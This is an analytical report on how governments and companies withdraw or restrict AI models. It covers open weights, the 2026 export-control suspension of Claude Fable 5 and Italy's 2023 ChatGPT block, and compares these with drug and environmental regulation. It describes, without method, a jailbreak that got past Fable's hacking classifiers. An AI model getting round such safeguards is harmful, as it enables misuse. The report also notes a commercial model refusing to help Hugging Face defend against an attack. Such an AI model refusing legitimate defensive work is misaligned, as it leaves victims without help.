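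A company can promise not to retire a hosted model, but it may go bankrupt, change its mind or receive an order from a government. Publishing the weights is a stronger commitment because the company can't go back on it. This is presumably why the campaigners for GPT-4o asked OpenAI to release the weights. Published weights also benefit researchers. Kapoor and colleagues argue that developers of closed models undermine science by regularly retiring them, because researchers can no longer repeat experiments that used them.

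In July 2026, Hugging Face wanted an AI model to help it respond to a break-in by AI agents running on an OpenAI model. A leading commercial model refused, so the company used Z.ai's open-weights model GLM-5.2, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). The commercial provider had not withdrawn anything, and its safeguards may have been sensible for most users, but its rules about hacking kept a victim from getting help during an attack. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so its choice is not surprising, but the case shows that defenders can need a model whose restrictions they control.

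The political version of this argument is even stronger. A government that can order a company to switch off a model can also order it to cut off journalists, an opposition party or a foreign country. A single order to the provider may be enough if the model is hosted, but if the weights are open, the government would have to find and seize every copy. In August 2026 the United States was considering a ban on open-weight AI, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*. Such a ban could stop American companies from publishing new weights, but it would not remove the models people had already downloaded. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*. If Beijing told its developers to stop publishing weights, people abroad could keep using the ones they had.

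Downloading a model protects users against its withdrawal, but this protection has limits. A downloaded model does not improve, so it becomes outdated as other models advance. People who rely on a hosting company to run the model can lose access if the company drops it. Governments can also punish people for using a model even when they can't take it away. The Pentagon ordered its contractors to stop using Claude, and it could have given the same order about any open-weight model.

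### Should the most capable weights stay closed?

Several proposals try to keep most of these benefits while withholding the weights of the most powerful models. Toh and Jain suggest three tiers. Anyone could download models meant for learning, models for research and business would come with more conditions as their abilities grew, and only identified users could use the most capable models, through a service that the operator can shut off. They want independent bodies to set the tiers because developers now judge their own models. Özcan and colleagues argue that a developer should have to show that a model is safe before publishing the weights, rather than treat openness as a goal in itself.

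The argument for such limits is that an attacker needs to find only one way in, while a defender has to protect everything and can't use an unreliable tool on important systems. Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards thinking that AI would favour attackers, at least in the short term. Companies that sell closed models tend to agree about the danger. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that within days of the GLM-5.3 announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with leading hacking skills. OpenAI has a commercial interest in restricting free competitors, so independent evidence matters, and AISI's tests provide some.

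Governments have been reluctant to go this far. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president, concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government develop the ability to monitor them and to act if the evidence changed. Models have since become much more capable, particularly at hacking, so the agency's conclusion is a poor guide to the newest ones.

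Protection against revocation does not usually require the best model available, so the two sides conflict less than they appear to. Hugging Face got the help it needed from a model four to seven months behind the leaders in cybersecurity, and a small business or a dissident group will often manage with one that is a year old. The added risk of misuse comes mainly from models that can do something no freely available model can. Keeping only those models' weights closed for a few months would preserve most of the protection against revocation and give defenders time to prepare.

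People who worry about concentrated power reply, with good reason, that a permanent delay keeps the same few organisations permanently ahead. In a contest between a state and its critics, or between a large company and its smaller rivals, each side's strength depends on how its model compares with its opponent's. Their argument is stronger the longer the delay lasts. If closed models began to improve much faster than open ones, a six-month delay could also create a large difference in what each side can do. A rule that kept the most capable weights closed would then need to give outsiders access another way, such as through a hosted service whose operator could not cut off a lawful user without an independent hearing.

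## What happened when governments ordered deployed models offline?

In June 2026 an order from the US government led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, offline for 19 days. Three years earlier, Italy blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. Both were hosted services, so access could end almost immediately, and each came back after its company made changes. Researchers have used both interruptions to measure what programmers lost.

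### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*. The company gave Mythos 5, a less restricted version of Fable, only to selected partners for defensive security work. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that appear to seek or give help with hacking.

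Two days later Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told White House officials that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past those safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the call was about something else, and that the officials encouraged Jassy to take the matter to the treasury secretary. On Friday 12 June the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

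The formal order arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, Washington time. It was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own employees, access to either model. News Times (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report, said the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

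The order left Americans free to use both models. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off.

That evening, the programmer Simon Willison had a script sending Fable a greeting about once a minute. Willison (2026) recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the 36th greeting got a cheerful reply, but the 37th, at 9:59 pm, got an error message recommending Opus 4.8, an older Claude model. The error came just over four and a half hours after the letter arrived.

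Other users had to work out for themselves what had happened. theahura (2026) writes in *Tech Things* that the model vanished while an AI agent was using it to work on a computer game. The blogger suspected a usage limit, then a fault in some custom software, and was already looking through the code when a friend explained that the government had banned Fable. On the forum of Cursor, a code editor, people posted error messages in a thread called *Fable 5 Model Not Available*, though an unrelated fault seems to have caused some of them. One customer had just upgraded to a bigger plan to use Fable and wanted a refund. Another, who reported spending thousands of dollars a month on Cursor, refused to finish a project with any other model.

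The law firm Greenberg Traurig suggested in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies look for every tool that might call the models, including suppliers' products that could still be sending requests. It also warned that a replacement model might need its own review. Few companies can have built much on Fable in three days, so this was probably only a nuisance for most of them.

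### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

The government was concerned that anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would have one of the best hacking tools in existence. Anthropic had kept earlier models of this class from the public for the same reason. Administration officials told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that opened up the underlying model's full hacking abilities. A senior official also called Anthropic's response reckless. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to fix anything and complained that the first call had included a demand to take the model down but no details.

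Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. No other department had reviewed the order, and Kessler said no such review was required. S&P Global (2026) reported the testimony but no findings from the evaluation.

Anthropic disputed how much capability the jailbreak had unlocked. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. When Anthropic tested weaker models, many of them, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models.

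The marginal-risk argument is strong for these specific results, since people could get them from other models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it had reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and officials could repeat the comparison.

It is unclear whether the order was reasonable on 12 June. Officials had learned that an outsider had got past the safeguards within days of the launch, and they could not know what the next attempt would turn up. If they were worried about the safeguards in general, the harmless first results were only mildly reassuring. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. It suspected that no developer could prevent narrow jailbreaks,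 and argued that removing models because of them would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

The officials said the jailbreak unlocked everything, while Anthropic said it unlocked routine defensive work. Later events fit Anthropic's account better. CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, examined both the original and the improved safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

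### On what terms did Fable return?

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day on Anthropic's own services and was due to return later on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

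The main change to Fable was a new classifier, which blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique that Amazon reported. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Fable's safeguards already blocked many such requests by design. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the classifier filters requests but leaves the ability in the model, and that tuning it to one known technique doesn't protect against techniques nobody has found yet. The government therefore accepted at the end of June much the same general risk it had apparently found intolerable on June 12. Officials may have come to think the risk was smaller, or they may have cared more about the promises that came with the classifier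 than about the classifier itself.

Anthropic promised to give government evaluators earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It also promised to provide staff and computing power for joint research, and to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, described similar terms, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. In return for the end of the licence requirement, Anthropic would look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity.

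### Who wanted the model back?

A reversal in under three weeks may be evidence that governments find it hard to keep a released model offline, depending on what caused the reversal.

Users probably had little to do with it. Some complained and asked for refunds, but Herrera and Nolan describe no role for users in the talks in their account of the first week. Users had also had only three days to grow attached to Fable, whereas GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for over a year before its first removal.

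Anthropic pressed much harder. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly spent the first weekend on the phone with the administration, after the company had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic was also preparing to go public and, as Bove notes, investors would worry that the government might switch off the company's products whenever it liked. That gave Anthropic reason both to fight the order and to settle, and the four promises suggest that it settled on fairly generous terms.

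The US government had reasons both to restore the models and to restrict them. Federal agencies were among the first to get Mythos 5 back, which suggests that the government wanted the model for itself, although a cautious regulator would also start with vetted organisations because they are less likely than the public to misuse a model. Members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department on 18 June about the effects on American competitiveness (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). While Fable was offline, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 held some of the top places in benchmark rankings by default. The National Security Agency, however, had reportedly been pushing for emergency controls even before Fable's launch. Anthropic's relations with the government were also already poor because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

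The negotiations were private, so the evidence doesn't show which of these pressures led officials to lift the controls. If the new classifier satisfied them, the government would have kept a product off the market until its maker repaired it, and the reversal is not evidence of how hard it is to sustain a withdrawal. If they gave in to lobbying or to their own need for the model, the case supports the view that withdrawals are politically hard to sustain.

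In one respect, this case counts against the idea that removal is harder than refusal. The US government took part in testing Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Three days after launch, it forced the model offline, apparently the first time Washington had done this to a commercial AI product (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The main change in between was that officials heard about Amazon's finding. Release can therefore make removal easier by producing new evidence of a problem. The government also has different legal powers over a model before and after launch (*Why do regulators find it harder to remove a product than to refuse one?*).

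### Did programmers miss Fable?

Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, used the suspension as a natural experiment. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable during its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable. For both groups, Hua counted how many of their public GitHub pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) were accepted, or merged, within a week.

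The Fable users switched almost at once, mostly to Opus 4.8. They credited Fable in 82% of their pull requests while it was available, but in fewer than 1% during the suspension, when they credited Opus 4.8 in 75%. Their merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable than without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). They opened about as many pull requests during the suspension (an average of 5.0 a day) as before Fable's release (4.8).

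These measures could miss a good deal. Even before Fable came out, projects had merged about 93% of the developers' pull requests within a week, so the rate had little room to rise. In a sample that Hua checked, pull request authors had done 95% of the merging, so a merge mostly shows that the author was satisfied. A developer who spent an evening on a job Fable would have done in an hour may also still have finished it within the week.

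Hua's data also allow a nearly direct test of the asymmetry. If losing a model leaves people worse off than never having had it, the Fable users should have done worse during the suspension than before the launch, relative to developers who never used Fable. On that comparison, their merge rate was 2.6 points higher, with an uncertainty range from 1.1 points lower to 6.2 points higher. Having Fable for three days and then losing it did no measurable damage to this kind of output. The result is narrow, because three days is too short for skills to fade and merge rate doesn't measure how annoyed people were.

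When Fable came back, its former users credited it in only 27% of their pull requests. Opus 4.8 may have been good enough for most of their work, or the new classifier may have interrupted them too often. Price probably mattered too, since subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable, and from 8 July they had to pay for it separately. Developers may also have stayed with Opus 4.8 out of status quo bias, since most were used to it after 19 days. If so, a withdrawal gets easier to sustain once people are used to the replacement, which would also help explain why OpenAI's second removal of GPT-4o lasted.

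### Italy's block on ChatGPT

The Italian Data Protection Authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023, about four months after its launch, saying that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data. The authority lifted the block in late April after OpenAI responded to its concerns, partly by adding disclosures.

In the first study of the effects, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared about 8,200 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a finished version of some software fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. Such releases are rare, so this was a drop from roughly 2.4% of users a day to 1.2%. Broader measures of output did not change significantly, and the study found no effect among Italians who listed no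 organisation.

The same economists later replaced this paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It followed over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain for four working days before the block and four after it. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italians closed fewer issues (reports of bugs and other tasks). Less experienced users, who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days after the block. The economists suggest that these users had been losing time to ChatGPT's faulty answers, but say that ChatGPT may simply have distracted them.

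*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered a longer period and found losses. It compared 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week block to four weeks after it. Losing ChatGPT lowered developers' productivity by 6.4% and their use of programming languages new to them by 8.4%. When access returned, code reviews, discussions and similar exchanges rose by 9.6%.

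The two groups of researchers disagree most about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that ChatGPT had raised beginners' productivity the most. The two groups measured output differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Beginners may also have managed well for a few days on work they already understood and got stuck later. The four-week study is more relevant to a lasting withdrawal, but even four weeks is short.

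Some Italians got round the block, most simply by using a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. In their first study, Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated that the share of Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 percentage points on the first working day, and by 21 points on average over the week. Italians' use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%, while ordinary use of Tor barely changed. The searches don't show how many people went on to use a VPN, and the researchers had no daily figures on VPN use. If many programmers kept their access this way, the studies understate how much worse off they would have been without ChatGPT. Bonabi and colleagues checked for this and thought it unlikely to have changed their results much.

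Anthropic switched Fable off everywhere, so an order aimed at foreigners took the model away from Americans too. Tech Policy Press (2026) rightly called export controls a "blunt tool", but the bluntness also made the suspension hard to evade, since a VPN would have been no help. If Anthropic had been able to block only foreign users, some of them would no doubt have borrowed an American's account.

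### What would a clean test need?

Neither case properly compares people who lost a capability with people who never had it. The Italian studies compare people who lost ChatGPT with people who kept it, which measures how useful ChatGPT was, not whether losing it is worse than never having had it. Hua's control group had never used Fable, but the developers who lost it had chosen to try it in its first three days, and may have differed from the controls in ways that affected the results.

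A provider could run a better test by picking 200 customers at random, giving 100 of them a new model for six months before taking it away, and never offering it to the rest. Six months would give people time to build the model into their work. If the first group ended up with lower output, higher costs or more unhappy staff than the second, the difference would be due to having had the model and lost it. The customers would also need to have no close substitute, unlike Fable's users, who could turn to Opus 4.8, and Italian programmers, who still had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology.

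Such a trial would measure the cost to customers but not the political difficulty. Measuring that would require comparing how often, and for how long, the same regulator refused similar models before launch and removed them afterwards, with the same powers and equally good evidence. Governments have ordered too few models offline for anyone to make this comparison yet. Both orders were also provisional. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", and the Italian authority acted while it investigated. A government that wanted to keep a widely used model offline permanently might meet much more resistance than Lutnick or the Italian authority did.

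## Why do regulators find it harder to remove a product than to refuse one?

Permanently removing a product usually takes a regulator far longer than refusing it would have, even when the evidence is the same. A regulator can refuse a product mostly by waiting for the seller to make its case, but to remove one it must make its own case against people who already depend on the product, often under laws that exempt products sold before those laws took effect.

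### Who has to prove the case?

The seller of a new medicine has to show that it works and is safe enough. Once a product is on sale, the regulator usually has to show that something is wrong with it. This shift in the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose whoever bears the burden must show a 90% probability of being right, and the studies so far put a product's chance of being safe at 60%. The seller could not get it approved, but if it were already on sale, the regulator could not get it removed. The same is true of any product whose chance of being safe is between 10% and 90%.

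Asbestos is an extreme example. Under a 1976 law, the US Environmental Protection Agency had to show that a chemical already in use posed an unreasonable risk before restricting it. The agency spent ten years preparing a ban on most asbestos products and issued it in 1989. Two years later, when it was already widely accepted that asbestos causes cancer, a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate. The agency did not ban the last type still imported until 2024, after Congress had changed the law.

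### Who loses from a removal?

When a regulator removes a product, the people who lose from the decision know who they are. Suppose a product earns its maker $10 million a year and does $2 of harm a year to each of 10 million people. The harm totals $20 million a year, so removing the product would be worthwhile. But the maker will pay lawyers to fight the removal, and hardly anyone will write to a regulator about $2. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why small groups with a lot at stake tend to organise better than large groups with little at stake.

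When regulators refuse the same product, the maker loses only the profits it hoped for, and most would-be customers never learn what they missed. Investors have not yet paid for factories or sales staff. Loss aversion probably widens the difference (*Why does losing something weigh more than never having had it?*).

People often resist a removal for more sympathetic reasons than protecting a company's profits. In 2010 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, proposed withdrawing midodrine, a blood-pressure drug, because nobody had completed the studies needed to confirm its benefit. Patients and doctors protested, and the drug stayed on sale. They may have been right, because people who have arranged their lives around a treatment lose more from its removal than they would have lost from its refusal. A regulator can therefore reasonably ask for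 better evidence before removing a treatment than before refusing one.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of the economy and daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of Collingridge's examples, a British royal commission in the early 1900s thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. When the larger problems became clear, people had already built towns around driving.

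Naito argues that users' attachment to a chatbot shortens the time for regulating it. In this version of the dilemma, users' feelings make control difficult. Naito suggests that providers watch for signs such as sustained daily use, so that they can tell when that time is running out.

The dilemma describes a tendency, and its two halves can come apart. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch, when few customers had built anything on it, so knowledge arrived while control was still cheap. With an open-weight model the opposite can happen, because control may be impossible from the first day, long before anyone knows the effects. Collingridge's advice was to prefer technologies that people can correct later, which is the subject of *How can a deployment be built so that it can be undone?*

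### Twelve years of Makena

Medicines are the best-documented comparison, because drug regulators often publish the evidence and arguments behind a removal. Makena was a weekly injection for pregnant women who had already had a premature baby. The FDA gave it accelerated approval, which allows a drug for a serious condition to be sold based on early evidence that it will probably help. In one trial, just over a third of the women given the drug gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with more than half of those given a placebo. The trial was too small to show whether the babies were healthier, so the FDA required a second one.

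The second trial had nearly four times as many women as the first. About 11% of each group gave birth before 35 weeks, and the babies of women who took Makena were no healthier. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) describes most of what followed, and the FDA (2023) gives the final date.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 February 2011 | The FDA approves Makena |
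| March 2019 | The manufacturer announces that the second trial has failed |
| 5 October 2020 | The FDA's drug centre proposes withdrawal |
| 18 August 2021 | The FDA grants the manufacturer a hearing |
| 17–19 October 2022 | The hearing takes place |
| 6 April 2023 | The FDA withdraws Makena and eight generic versions |

Doctors could therefore prescribe Makena for four years after a second trial failed to confirm its benefit. The law favoured the FDA, which could withdraw the drug if that trial failed to verify the benefit and did not have to prove that Makena was useless. The manufacturer, Covis Pharma, and all 15 of the FDA's voting advisers agreed that the trial had not verified the benefit.

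Even so, the burden of proof shifted in some people's minds. Thirteen advisers voted that the evidence did not show that Makena worked, and one voted that it did. The remaining adviser abstained because the evidence did not show that it *didn't* work. Another adviser, Ellenberg, thought the two trials together put everyone "back to square zero". A new drug in that position could not have been sold, but Makena could stay on sale until the FDA had finished its procedure.

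Covis argued that withdrawal would leave women from minority communities, who face a disproportionate risk of premature birth, without a treatment. Some patients said they believed the drug had helped them, and many medical organisations supported keeping it. Covis also offered to limit the drug to women at higher risk while it ran another trial. "Nobody needs a drug that doesn't work," Ellenberg replied, and the advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market.

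Conflicting evidence caused part of the delay. The first trial had been encouraging, and it was reasonable to ask why the second was not, though *17-Alpha-Hydroxyprogesterone vs. Placebo for Preventing of Recurrent Preterm Birth*, a later review of randomised trials, also found no benefit. Makena had risks, including blood clots, but the main complaint was that it did not work. Strong evidence of serious harm can lead to much faster removal. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in September 2004, about a week after hearing that a trial had linked it to heart attacks and strokes, though some researchers had been worried about the drug for years.

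Vioxx's maker chose to take it off the market, as companies commonly do. According to RAPS's *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, the FDA has largely relied on companies to withdraw drugs voluntarily after failed confirmatory trials. Makena is a case where the company refused.

Congress changed the law on 29 December 2022, while the Makena case was still open. MPR News' *FDA has new leverage over companies looking for a quicker drug approval* (2023) quotes Reshma Ramachandran, a doctor who had lobbied for reform, as saying that the Makena hearings seemed to push Congress to act. Covington's *Return of the UFA Riders* (2022) says the FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. Companies must report on the trial's progress every 180 days. They no longer have the right to the kind of hearing that Covis had, but get a meeting, a written appeal and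 a public comment period instead.

Requiring the trial to start earlier may matter more than the faster procedure. A company has a strong reason to start the trial quickly if it can't sell the drug otherwise, but once the drug is approved, it benefits from delay because it can keep selling in the meantime.

### Rules that spare what already exists

Lawmakers can avoid a fight over removal by exempting existing products from new rules, which is called grandfathering. Economists have studied its effects most closely in environmental law. From 1970 the US Clean Air Act set strict limits for new power plants and much looser ones for many existing plants. The economist Robert Stavins explained in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006) that if a new plant needs expensive pollution controls and an old one does not, owners will keep the old one running for longer. The air may then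 stay dirtier for years than under a uniform but weaker rule.

Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue measured the effect in 1993, using data on 44 American electricity companies from 1969 to 1983. They estimated that stricter regulation of new plants had raised the average age of the companies' equipment by about three years, but they did not find that this ageing had significantly increased emissions. Their study is therefore stronger evidence that grandfathering keeps old products in use than that it defeats the purpose of the rules.

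Grandfathering is partly justified because fitting controls to a new plant is often cheaper than fitting them to an old one, and because owners invested under the old rules in good faith. It is also politically convenient, because the owners of existing plants can lobby, while the owners of future ones may not yet exist. Jonathan Nash and Richard Revesz (2007) accepted that some relief might be fair but objected to letting it last indefinitely. An old plant could lose its exemption if its owner modified it substantially, so owners had a reason to avoid upgrades or to argue that large ones were routine maintenance.

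### How does the AI Act treat what is already on sale?

The EU's AI Act contains a similar exemption. Under *Article 111*, the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, apply to a system already on the market only if its design later changes significantly. The Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies this by the need for legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of use. The exemption is only temporary for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users have until August 2030 to comply.

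In 2026 the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, enlarged the exemption by delaying the high-risk rules, which had been due to apply from August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The cut-off for the exemption moved with them. A screening tool that a company starts selling in November 2027 can be exempt from the rules as long as its design stays much the same, while an identical tool that goes on sale two months later has to comply.

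The Digital Omnibus cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight as reasons for amending the Act. These are good reasons to postpone the rules, since companies can hardly follow standards that don't exist. They are weaker reasons to exempt every system sold in the meantime, because lawmakers could have delayed the rules and still required those systems to comply eventually.

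The exemption may be worth less for AI than it was for power plants, because software changes so often. A company that rebuilds its screening tool around a new model may well have changed the design significantly enough to lose the exemption. But as with power plants, some sellers may put off an improvement to keep the exemption, even if the improvement would make the product safer.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, get extra time instead of a lasting exemption. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while later models must comply from release. That extra time can outlast a product. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and plans to shut down the model's last main API versions almost seven months before the 2027 deadline.

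### Has the EU removed a model?

Developers do not need the European Commission's approval to release a general-purpose model in the EU, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes its powers. The Commission can demand information, test a model, and require the provider to reduce risks or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before ordering a provider to do anything, the Commission normally holds talks in which the provider can offer commitments, and the Commission can then make those commitments binding.

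The Commission therefore has to do most of the work, finding the problem and gathering the evidence while the model stays available. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A developer can also know far more about its model than the Commission does. The Commission can reduce this disadvantage by demanding information and access, and it can fine a provider that gives misleading answers.

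The Commission does not appear to have ordered any model off the market by early December 2026. Its first formal step was to send requests for information to more than 30 providers on 24 August, as Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. None of the steps Cornelißen lists up to that point was a removal.

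Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will never use the power. The threat may also persuade providers to fix problems during the talks, so outsiders might see few removals even if the power were working well.

### A ban on something people were using

Article 111 does not exempt systems that the AI Act prohibits. On 2 December 2026 the EU extended its prohibitions to AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and to those that make child sexual abuse material. Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that the ten most-visited "nudifier" websites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in the October before the ban. The ban applied to existing websites too, little more than four months after the amendment entered into force.

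The ban is good evidence that lawmakers can outlaw a capability already in wide use when the politics are favourable. Removing a product usually creates visible losers and hidden beneficiaries, but here that pattern was nearly reversed. The victims are identifiable, most of them women and girls, and few customers will campaign in public to keep such a service. Ordinary users of image generators also lose little, because a general-purpose generator can stay on the market if its provider has reasonable safeguards against making the forbidden images.

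Enforcing the ban is proving harder. On the day it began, Mantzarlis could still reach nine of the ten websites from Germany and Italy. According to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026), the only site that appeared to have gone was governed by Estonian law. In a test with an AI-generated picture of a nonexistent person, none of the ten sites tested rejected the image because of its content, and six showed a nude result for free. The test can't prove that the sites would treat a real person's photo the same way, but it gives little reason to trust the consent boxes that many of them rely on.

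National authorities share enforcement with the EU's AI Office, and some countries were not ready. Austria had still not named a responsible authority, according to a press release from its Green party (Grüne, 2026). 高 reports that by March only eight member states had told the Commission their main contact point for AI supervision. Penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta on the ban's first day how they were keeping nudification apps from spreading.

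These difficulties are weak evidence that removal is harder than refusal. If the EU had required nudifier sites to get approval before opening, many of the same operators would probably have opened without it, and the authorities would have had to chase them in the same way. At least two of the sites send photos to a model that they label as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, so a new operator could replace a closed site fairly cheaply. So far, the ban has mainly removed the legal right to offer the capability.

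### The cost of refusing too much

The difficulty of removing products is one reason to require approval before release, and thalidomide is the classic example. Doctors in West Germany, Britain and many other countries gave the sedative to pregnant women until its makers withdrew it, mostly from late 1961, and at least 10,000 children were born with severe damage. In the United States, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly asked for better evidence and never approved the drug. Only a small number of American children were affected, most of them through trial samples that doctors had handed out.

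But a regulator that approves too slowly also causes harm, and fewer people notice. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and the regulator takes two years longer than necessary to approve it. About 2,000 people die whom the drug would have saved, but their families may never have heard of it. If the regulator approves a drug that kills 50 people, their families will know whom to blame. An official who wants to avoid criticism will err towards delay, even when delay kills more people.

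It is hard to measure how much this happens. Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that stricter American rules, passed in 1962 after thalidomide, had more than halved the number of new drugs. Later economists pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in Britain, so the American rules probably explain only part of the fall. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. A typical trial allows a 2.5% chance that a useless drug will pass. They calculated that patients with pancreatic cancer, which kills most of them quickly, would be better off if that chance were roughly 25%. The exact figure depends on how one values the two harms, but a single standard for every disease is unlikely to be right.

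Regulators do respond when the victims of delay can organise. People with AIDS protested in the late 1980s that they would die waiting for drugs, and in 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval, which it later gave to Makena. Accelerated approval gets useful drugs to patients sooner, but some of the drugs approved this way turn out not to work, and the FDA then has to remove them. A regulator can more safely approve products early if it can remove them easily.

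### What happens if nobody acts?

The default differs between systems, and whatever the default preserves is hard to change.

| Rule | Who has to make the case | What happens while the evidence is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Seller needs approval first | The seller | The product stays off the market |
| Seller needs no approval | The regulator | The product stays on the market |
| Approval expires unless renewed | The seller, repeatedly | The product leaves when its approval runs out |

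Most AI models fall under the second rule, so a developer can establish a product before any authority has formed a view of it. New medicines start under the first rule, where harmful delay is the more persistent mistake. After approval, though, many medicines are in much the same position as AI models, as Makena was. The US order against Fable 5 worked so fast partly because it changed the default. Anthropic then needed a licence to give foreigners access, so the government could wait for the company to satisfy it.

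In November 2026 a French expert commission proposed regulating consumer AI more like medicines. According to Le Fil IA's *Pour rester en France, ChatGPT et Gemini pourraient devoir passer un examen* (2026), services such as ChatGPT would need an assessment of their effects to go on sale in France and to stay on sale. Professional tools would be exempt. Applying the requirement to continued sale would let regulators act on later evidence without carrying the whole burden of proof.

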